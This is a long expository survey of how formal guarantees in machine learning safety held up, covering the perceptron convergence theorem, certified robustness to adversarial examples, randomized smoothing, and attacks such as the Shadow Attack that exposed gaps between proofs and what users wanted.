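# How past guarantees in machine learning safety research held up over time

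## What is a guarantee about a learned system, and how can it fail?

Machine learning is a way of making programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. The best-known kind of program made this way is the neural network, a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the examples. A classifier is a program, often a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine, such as an aircraft's speed and heading, and picks the machine's next action.

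Engineers can read an ordinary program and argue from its text that it does what it should. They can almost never do this with a neural network's weights, and good results on test examples don't show how the network behaves on other inputs. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore tried to guarantee properties of learned systems, for example that no small change to an image alters its label, that a controller avoids collisions, or that a model does not reveal its training data.

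### The general form

These claims fit one template:

> For every input x in a set X, under assumptions A, the system S satisfies property P.

Some claims include the qualifier "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ (delta) is a small number such as 0.05. The specification is the formal statement of the property.

For neural networks, the template is usually simpler. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as a condition on the input that implies a condition on the output, for all inputs. Robustness, for example, requires every input within a small distance of a given image to produce nearly the same output as that image. For a classifier, this usually means the same label, and the certified radius is the distance within which the label has been proved to stay the same. No training set contains all these inputs,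 so a network cannot learn the property from data alone.

Another example comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and the oldest benchmark in the field. Its network takes five measurements of the user's aircraft and an intruder, and returns one of five advisories. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and closing in.

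Property 3 concerns a single answer from the network. Whether the two aircraft stay apart depends on what the pilot does with the advice and how the aircraft respond, and the specification covers neither. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) identify three things that a claim about outcomes needs: a specification, a verifier, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. They point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs.

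### Four kinds of support

A proof derives the property from the assumptions by logical steps and can cover infinitely many inputs at once. An exhaustive check runs the system on every member of X, which works for a controller with three switches and eight settings but is infeasible for images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and if each one can only stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are already about 10^374 possible pictures.

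A statistical bound is a claim about cases outside a sample, inferred from that sample, with a stated probability of being wrong. It depends on an assumption about where the sample came from, usually that its cases were drawn independently from the same distribution as those the system will meet in use. An empirical estimate is only the score on the tested cases. Fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which a simpler model gives the same output as the network it imitates, is an empirical estimate unless someone adds a bound.

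People mistake estimates of a system's failure rate for bounds on it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car covers a million miles with no intervention from its test driver, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. But if failures are independent, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and a test of that length can rule out only rates above about three per million with 95% confidence. Even that bound holds only while conditions stay the same, and the same paper notes that human drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Testing gives less assurance still when people try to make a system fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

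When a guarantee rests on a proof about a particular network, a program usually produces the proof. Researchers call the program a verifier, or a certifier if it only issues certificates, which are statements that the property holds. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Users miss some true guarantees if a verifier is sound but incomplete, and may rely on false ones if it is unsound.

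### Five places where a guarantee can fail

1. The proof may contain a mistake.
2. The specification may leave out part of what people wanted, or state the wrong thing.
3. The assumptions about the world may be false where the system operates.
4. The system actually run may differ from the mathematical object in the proof.
5. The software that does the checking may have a bug, and report success where there is none.

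The best count of how often each part fails comes from outside machine learning. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the study found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The other eleven involved the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, where the programmers had made false assumptions. For instance, one server crashed when a client's request arrived in two pieces, because its code assumed that one read would fetch the whole request.

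The study found no bugs in the protocols the proofs covered, after more than eight months of looking. Unverified systems of the same kind have many. So the proofs worked, and the problems were outside what they covered. Three research prototypes are a small sample, though, and the study concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may undercount faults in compilers or operating systems.

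The most alarming failure was in the checking. The verifier's reasoning core was fine, but the build tool for one system, IronFleet, read only the first message of the verifier's output. If the underlying prover had crashed, the notice came in the next message, so the tool missed it and reported that the program had passed. After such a crash, it would pass any program, even one that asserted something false.

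Neural networks have their own version of the fourth problem. Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Verifiers also work on a translation of the network into a common file format, and the translation may not match the original. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the format does not formally define its operations. For example, its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence.

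### Broken, narrowed and intact

A guarantee is broken when someone finds a case within its stated range where it is false. It is narrowed when it still holds, but over a smaller range or under more assumptions than its readers or authors had thought. Otherwise it is intact.

Suppose a certificate guarantees that a model will give the same label to an image and to every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate is refuted if the model gives any of those versions a different label. An attack that changes pixels by 0.05, or rotates the picture, does not refute it, because the certificate never covered those images. Such an attack may still matter a great deal to whoever bought the system. It shows that the threat model, the statement of what an attacker may know, change and control, was too narrow for the system's intended use. Refuting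 a probabilistic claim, such as "correct with probability at least 0.99", takes more failures than the 1% allowance can plausibly explain, so one failure is not enough.

Two of the bugs reported by Fonseca and colleagues are examples of narrowing. Chapar, a system for storing data on several servers, came with a proof that no user sees the effect of an event without being able to see its cause. Its servers exchanged updates by a method that can duplicate or lose packets, and Fonseca and colleagues built a case in which a user read a reply and then found that the request it answered had vanished. Chapar's developers replied that the property holds whenever the communication conditions in their formal model hold. They were right, so the theorem stands, but anyone running the actual server had a weaker guarantee than they thought.

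IronFleet's gap was in its specification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that stops the server from carrying out the same request twice, and the program still verified. The developers did not accept this as a bug because they did not understand the property to include that protection. They added a comment to the source code to clarify this limit.

### An old example: the perceptron theorem

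The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early learning machine, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it keeps a list of weights w, one for each number in the input x. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products to get w·x, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. The weights start at zero and change only when the output differs from the correct label y, in which case w is replaced with w + yx.

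The theorem about this rule is usually named after the mathematician Albert Novikoff, who presented a short proof in 1962. Suppose that no input is longer than R, and that some weight vector w* of length 1 classifies every example correctly with margin g, meaning that y(w*·x) is always at least g. Then the rule makes at most (R/g)² mistakes.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) and many textbooks give the argument in a few lines. It bounds the length of the weight vector w from below and above. Each correction adds at least g to w·w*, so after M mistakes w is at least Mg long. A correction happens only when w misclassifies an example or gives it a score of zero, so each one adds at most R² to the squared length of w, and after M mistakes w is at most R√M long. Therefore Mg ≤ R√M, which rearranges to M ≤ (R/g)².

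With R = 1 and g = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes, regardless of the number or order of the examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that the limit doesn't depend on the number of dimensions either. But it does depend on how a mistake is defined. The textbook's version also counts answers that were correct by too small a margin, and its bound for the same values is 300.

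The perceptron convergence theorem still holds. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, complained that the first proofs were "somewhat cloudy" and had made reasonable people doubt the result. His own report shows that the corrections must end but does not give the modern formula, (R/g)², which follows from the same two growth rates. Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025), in *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, used a proof-checking program to confirm that the algorithm stops with a correct answer if and only if a separating boundary exists. Their proof is for arbitrary-precision numbers, so it does not close the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic.

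Novikoff included the main condition in his statement of the result: the corrections end "provided such a satisfactory assignment exists". One bad label can make such an assignment impossible. If two copies of the same picture are labelled +1 and −1, the first correction adds the picture to the weights, the next subtracts it, and the rule goes back and forth forever. The user cannot tell from a long run whether a satisfactory assignment exists. After 10,000 mistakes with R = 1, the user can conclude only that the margin, if there is one, is no greater than 0.01.

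Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013) note in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* that real data are typically not separable, and they give weaker bounds for that case. One is (R/g + √L)², where g is now a chosen target margin. L is the total amount, in units of g, by which a comparison vector falls short of that margin on the examples that triggered corrections. If L is 25 in the earlier example, the limit rises from 100 to 225. But L can keep growing as more noisy data arrive, so the limit is no longer fixed.

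The theorem also doesn't cover examples the machine hasn't seen. For those, Mohri and Rostamizadeh use a statistical bound, which applies to a suitably chosen set of weights from the training run and assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. After 10,000 examples, the future error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most the error rate during training plus about 22 percentage points. After a million examples, the addition falls to about 2.5 points. This guarantee is much looser than the number 100 might suggest.

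### The claims of 1958

Public claims about Rosenblatt's machine went much further than the theorem, and came before it. The Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, announced in its *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that recognises its surroundings "without any human training or control". The machine was still about a year from completion, and the demonstrations were simulations on an IBM computer. That July, a New York Times headline read "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

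Rosenblatt (1958) contributed to this by opening an article in his laboratory's magazine with nearly the same words as the newsletter. The article's later claims are more modest and can be tested. A small perceptron that has seen 100 squares and 100 circles should classify a new one correctly with probability 0.85. With unlimited training, that probability levels off at 0.887, so the machine would still get about one shape in nine wrong. He called the mathematics behind that limit a proof that the machine can generalise. He also conceded that the simple version, without an experimenter to correct it, drifts into giving the same response to everything.

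That concession is hard to reconcile with "without any human training". The later theorem doesn't support the slogan either, because it concerns a rule that needs the correct label after every mistake, whereas the rule in the 1958 article strengthens whichever units are active. Nobody could strictly disprove the slogan, because it named no set of inputs and no measurable property. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), Rosenblatt listed the reasons other scientists had reacted badly to the perceptron. He blamed the popular press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but the first reason on his list was the lack of mathematical rigour in the early reports.

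## Did the first proofs of robustness to altered inputs survive attack?

The perceptron theorem limits how many mistakes a machine makes while it learns. The guarantees that researchers began to publish in 2017 concern a trained network that someone is trying to fool.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Training uses the gradient, which is how fast the error changes with each weight, to adjust the weights and lower the error. Attackers usually make adversarial examples by calculating the gradient for the pixels instead and adjusting them to raise the error. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The network mislabelled 1.07% of the test pictures,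 but 81.68% when an attack changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers limit the distance between the original picture and the attacker's altered version. The per-pixel distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A Euclidean limit of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel from black (0) to white (1), or a hundred pixels by 0.1 each.

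### Defences that rested on failed attacks

By early 2018, most researchers who proposed a defence supported it by attacking their own network and reporting that the attacks failed. This is weak evidence, because the attacker may have searched badly. A few researchers offered a proof instead.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) tested nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The defences had no proofs, but were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits on the attacker stated for each defence.

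One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding unchanged when computing the network's answer, but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

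Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. The paper proposing it described an attack that accounts for many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over the random choices, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against per-pixel changes of 0.031. That figure is an empirical estimate, so a better attack could lower it. The study left out two defences with proofs, so it provides no evidence about them.

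### CLEVER, an estimate of a bound

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a robustness measure called CLEVER that does not depend on any particular attack. It starts from a sound theorem about the margin, which is the predicted label's score minus the next-highest label's score. If the margin can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from the original picture, the label cannot change within a distance of margin/L. With a margin of 2 and L = 4, that distance is 0.5.

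L is the steepest slope anywhere near the picture, and finding it for a large network took too much computation. CLEVER instead measures the slope at random nearby points and estimates the maximum with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. If the sample misses a steep patch and the estimate is 1, the score in the example is 2, which is four times too large.

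Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before it reaches a vulnerable network. The network stays as easy to fool as before, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER rates it as extremely robust. The theorem behind CLEVER does not allow functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very short ramps. If the ramps are short enough, a fixed number of random samples will almost surely miss them.

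Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is for designers who know how their network works. Such a designer can bypass the staircase with the same smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used. Weng and colleagues tried this on a large network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The average score against the closest rival label was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarse rounding of the pixels and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the added layers no longer inflated the score. An actual attack needed an average distance of 0.206.

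The reply handles the staircase when the user knows it is there, which Goodfellow had already granted was possible. He had objected that users can't tell from the score when something less obvious hides the slope. The reply also doesn't turn the estimate into a bound, because an average score below the average attack distance doesn't show that the score for any one picture avoids overstating its robustness.

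### The first proved radii

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used the same margin-over-slope argument but computed an upper limit on the slope instead of sampling it. They presented their results as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. They evaluated these guarantees in Euclidean distance, for kernel methods (an older kind of classifier) and for networks with one hidden layer of neurons between input and output. Bounding the slope only near the picture, rather than over all inputs, gave radii up to eight times larger. They left good bounds for deep networks as an open problem.

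Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, also used a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and trained it to make its own bound small. They claimed that on MNIST no attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1 "can cause more than 35% test error". The error was 4.2% without an attack and about 16% under the strong attack they tried.

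Wong and Kolter handled deeper networks. Their abstract describes an MNIST classifier that "provably has less than 5.8% test error for any adversarial attack" within the same limit of 0.1. Their results give 5.82%, so the abstract's bound is slightly too low. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 582 had no certificate. Under their strongest attack, the classifier got 411 of these wrong (4.11% of the test set), and it remained unknown whether another attack could succeed on the other 171. The error without an attack rose from 1.07% to 1.80%, and training took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as usual.

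These are statements about the neighbourhoods of particular test pictures. For digits nobody has yet written, the 5.82% is only an estimate. The bounds are also uninformative on networks not trained for them, as a comparison of two one-hidden-layer networks by Raghunathan and colleagues showed:

| Network trained with the method of | Error under attack | Proved limit, Raghunathan method | Proved limit, Wong and Kolter method |
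|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Wong and Kolter | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Both methods are sound, so all four limits are true. A limit of 99% is just no use to anyone.

### How bound propagation works

Wong and Kolter's method belongs to a family called bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each neuron can take. A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how it works. Each neuron computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

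- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- margin = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.2

The label stays the same as long as the margin is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.4) the neurons give 0.9 and 0.1, and the margin is 0.5. An attacker may move each input by 0.1. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, goes layer by layer:

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.1 and 0.3.
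3. h₁ therefore lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3.
4. The margin is at least 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1.

That is below zero, so the program issues no certificate. But the worst case in step 4 cannot happen, because h₁ can be 0.7 only if x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ can be 0.3 only if x₁ is 0.6. The method does not account for the two neurons sharing their inputs.

Wong and Kolter keep that connection by using straight lines. The second neuron's output bends at zero, so they bound it from above with the line joining its values at the two ends of its range. Here that line is h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. The first neuron's sum is always positive, so h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. Substituting both gives

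> margin ≥ −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 0.35

This is smallest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.1. The margin stays positive, so the program can certify the input. In this example 0.1 is also the true minimum, but in a real network each neuron whose range includes zero can add some slack, which carries through later layers. Computation also grows with the number of inputs and neurons. Wong and Kolter said their method, as it stood, was "completely infeasible" for ImageNet.

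### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, extended certification to ImageNet by certifying a different classifier from the one they trained. For any classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with spread s is added independently to each pixel. Others had proposed the method and proved smaller radii for it. Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that the available information can support.

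Suppose f gives label A to at least a share p of the noisy copies of a picture, with p above one half. Moving the picture by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. The worst possible f gives label A where the moved cloud is thinnest compared with the original. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that those places are everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move.

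That reduces the problem to one dimension. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Since a share p of the original cloud lies on the A side, the boundary is s × Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre. After the move the distance is s × Φ⁻¹(p) − r, and A keeps its majority as long as this is positive. So

> certified radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size. For any larger radius, there is some f with the same p for which g changes its label within that radius.

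Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program runs f on n noisy copies and derives a lower bound on p from the number that get label A. The best case is that all n do, which happens with probability pⁿ. At an error rate of 0.001, the program can rule out only values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, so its lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). With n = 100,000 the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8s, even for a classifier that gives every picture the same label and whose true radius is infinite. More samples help very little, since a radius of 4s takes about 218,000 copies and 5s takes about 24 million.

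Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of 500 sampled ImageNet test pictures at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Certifying larger distances lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 67% for the classifier used at 0.5 to 44% for the one used at 3. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so among 10,000 certificates one should expect at most ten bad ones. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this rules the method out where security must be absolute. The theorem also applies only to g, while the program people run estimates g by sampling. It therefore doesn't cover a problem that Cohen and colleagues point out, in which an attacker inside the certified radius pushes the vote close to a tie and the program often declines to answer.

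### Why the radius shrinks for per-pixel changes

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other distances. In 2020, several groups showed that this mostly does not work when the distance is measured by how much each pixel can change.

A guarantee with Euclidean radius R covers every change of up to R/√d to each number in a picture, where d is how many numbers the picture contains. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. A radius of 0.5 therefore protects against changes of 0.0013 per pixel, about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Matching the 0.1 per pixel of the MNIST proofs would take a radius of 39. With 100,000 samples, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation ten times the range from black to white.

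Changing the noise doesn't remove the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that if noise gives per-pixel robustness for every base classifier, its spread in 99% of the pixels must grow at least as fast as √d. Since brightness has a fixed range, the noise eventually hides the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that when the noise is independent for each pixel, Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice as d grows. As Cohen and colleagues had noted, higher resolution helps somewhat, because a picture with more pixels stays recognisable under more noise.

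These limits apply to methods that use only how often f returns each label, as Yang and Duan (2020) state for their version of the result in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) therefore looked for a more general framework.

For Gaussian noise of fixed spread s, the limit on the Euclidean radius is roughly 5s whatever the size of the picture, which is better than some later accounts suggest. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the radius shrinks as the number of input dimensions, d, grows, because the limit it cites contains a factor of 1/√d. But that limit also contains the typical length of the noise, which grows as s√d, so the two factors cancel.

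### Where the theorems stand

No published attack has refuted the theorems of Hein and Andriushchenko, Raghunathan and colleagues, Wong and Kolter, or Cohen and colleagues. But rounding errors can make a program issue a false certificate even when the theorem behind it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that an input with the wrong label can also have a certificate.

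*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, gives a second proof of the smoothing radius. It uses the fact that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance. A label loses its majority when this Φ⁻¹ value reaches zero, which takes a distance of at least s × Φ⁻¹(p). The proof uses the same margin-over-slope argument as in 2017, but with a slope that is known in advance.

Hein and Andriushchenko predicted in 2017 that guarantees based on a network's steepest slope over all inputs would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks, but this prediction has held up poorly. Researchers later designed deep networks whose slope cannot exceed 1. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), these networks and randomized smoothing now give the best results for Euclidean changes. According to the same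 paper, state-of-the-art results for per-pixel changes come from converting Euclidean certificates, which involves some loss.

Certified accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares smoothing methods on a third distance, the sum of all pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, a 2020 method certifies 69.8% of pictures at a distance of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3. On ImageNet, a 2019 method certifies 42.8% and 10.4% at those distances. The paper reports that its own method is more accurate than standard smoothing and certifies nearly ten times as fast. The theorem also holds for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, but in the same comparison older methods certify only 10% to 13% of pictures for these networks at a distance of 0.5, about what guessing among ten classes would score.

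## Did the certified property match what people wanted?

The theorems in the previous section guarantee that a classifier's label stays the same near a given input. People who use a classifier also want the label to be right, and to change when the picture changes to show something else. They also want protection from attackers who ignore the theorem's limit on how much the input can change. Researchers have found failures of all three kinds in systems whose proofs are correct.

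### Stable labels and correct labels

Papers often describe a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues object that it is a bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. If the model has mislabelled a picture, that nearest input may be one it gets right, and the certificate then guarantees that changes within the radius will leave the wrong label in place.

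One example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives every picture the same label with a fixed score of 0.75. For that score and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.34. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, the classifier would be right 10% of the time.

A classifier's label can be certified and still be wrong. When researchers publish accuracy figures, they usually count a certificate only if the label is correct, which they can check because they know the right labels for their test pictures. Someone who runs the classifier on new pictures doesn't have the right labels, so they can't check whether a certified label is correct.

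Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not show whether anyone has attacked the input. They add that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate. The first conclusion is correct, but the second goes too far if the user has good reason to think attackers can make only small changes.

Suppose a picture arrives with a certified radius of 0.5. If an attacker made it by moving some original picture by 0.5 or less, then the original lies within that radius, and the model would have given it the same label. So the attack achieved nothing. The label may still be wrong, but it would have been wrong without the attacker. It also follows that an attacker who turns a correctly labelled picture into a mislabelled one with a certified radius of 0.5 must have moved it by more than 0.5. (With randomized smoothing, all this carries the small error probability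 of the certificate.)

Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change the prediction, but they question whether real attackers stay within it. For example, an attacker can rotate a picture, which may change thousands of pixels by large amounts without looking suspicious.

### Large certificates on altered pictures

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built the Shadow Attack, which alters a picture so that it gets a certificate for the wrong label. Ordinary attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, so the altered picture is close to the boundary between two labels and has a small certified radius at best. The Shadow Attack searches for a large change that people are unlikely to notice. It penalises changes that are rough, shift the overall colour, or affect red, green and blue differently,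 so the result resembles soft shading. To get the certificate, it averages its objective over hundreds of noisy copies of the picture, much as the smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy copies.

"Breaking Certified Defenses" attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures, which the classifiers mislabelled, had larger certified radii on average than the originals at all four noise levels. At a noise standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the altered pictures averaged 0.65 and the originals 0.47. The paper's text makes the same claim for ImageNet, but its figures support this only at the lowest noise level, where the altered pictures averaged 0.31 and the originals 0.30. The altered pictures averaged 0.38 against 0.61 for the originals at a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.64 against 1.04 at a standard deviation of 1. The ImageNet attack was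 weaker because it tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels to save computation.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method based on bound propagation. For a per-pixel limit of 8/255, these networks certified a wrong label for about 33% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures and the right label for only 28% to 29% of the unaltered ones. A user who trusted certified answers more than uncertified ones would have been worse off under this attack.

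The attack showed that a certificate doesn't mean a label can be trusted. Despite the paper's title, it broke no certificate in the sense used here. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the certificates remain "technically correct", because the attack's changes to the input are larger than the certified distance.

### Can certificates help an attacker?

An attacker who knows a picture's certified radius can start searching just outside it, because no smaller change will work. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an earlier paper from Cullen's group, turned this idea into an attack. The paper reports that the attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

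These changes are still larger than the certified radius, so the guarantee holds. But smaller changes are harder to notice, and the attacker used the defender's certificates to find them. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would not stop an attacker who has a copy of the model, who can compute the certificates too.

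They also ask researchers to:

- describe certificates as limited assurances tied to a threat model, and study how users understand them;
- report computing time, memory and parallelism in a way that lets users compare different families of methods;
- test on data closer to real uses than MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet;
- explain what a radius means for a given dataset, since a radius of 2 might contain every other example or none;
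- cover more kinds of change and more kinds of model;
- write code that outsiders can audit, as the OpenDP project does for privacy software.

Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to lead users to skip other security measures. This is plausible, though they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with evidence about people who have used certified classifiers.

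### Changes that people see and the model ignores

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) stayed within the certified range, unlike the attacks above. They looked for small changes that make a picture of one digit look like a different digit to people without changing the model's label.

They targeted an MNIST network from 2019 with a proof that it labels at least 87% of the test pictures correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Changes of that size can remove most of the contrast, since black (0) can become 0.4 and white (1) can become 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell the digits apart.

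For each of 100 test pictures, a program searched for the most similar training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then changed the test picture to resemble that one as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

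| Altered pictures, limit 0.4 per pixel | Share in which people saw a new digit | Share in which the certified model agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

On the program's pictures, the model gave the original test label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificate. But when people see a 5, guaranteeing that the model will still answer "3" guarantees a wrong answer.

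Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of the defence but also call the proof "mathematically correct". Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different claims. The theorem is that the label given to the test picture will not change, and it still holds. The usual summary is that the network has 87% accuracy under attack. If accuracy means agreement with what people see in the altered picture, that summary is false even for alterations within the stated range.

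Choosing a smaller certified radius helps only partly. For any picture, some smallest change makes people see a different digit. If the certified radius is larger than that change, the model must be wrong about the changed picture. If the radius is smaller, larger changes in other directions that people would ignore may still fool the model. A better measure of distance would solve this if it always put pictures with the same human label closer together than pictures with different labels. But a program could then use that measure to label any new picture without error, by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as the original classification problem.

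They also found that training for robustness made this kind of error more common. They tested several models on the program's successful pictures at a limit of 0.4. An ordinary network gave the new label that people gave for 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% for a network with adversarial training. Even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

These results don't undermine every certificate. The experiment altered digits within limits of 0.3 and 0.4, and at 0.3 people saw a new digit in only 21% of the program's pictures and 26% of the handmade ones. It is therefore weak evidence against the MNIST proofs of Raghunathan and colleagues and of Wong and Kolter, which used a limit of 0.1. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a Euclidean change of 19, while Cohen and colleagues certified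 radii up to about 3. A smaller change could hide a smaller object, but most certified radii for photographs are still too small for this problem to appear.

### Counterexamples that are not errors

The same mismatch can make a good network look bad. A verifier reports a counterexample when it finds a nearby picture that the network labels differently, even if the new label is reasonable. Some handwritten digits are already ambiguous, and a slight change can make a sloppy 0 look like a 6.

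In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They ran a leading verifier, αβ-CROWN, on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. People could not inspect every counterexample, so the researchers used a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. They counted a label as reasonable if about 30% of the panel chose it.

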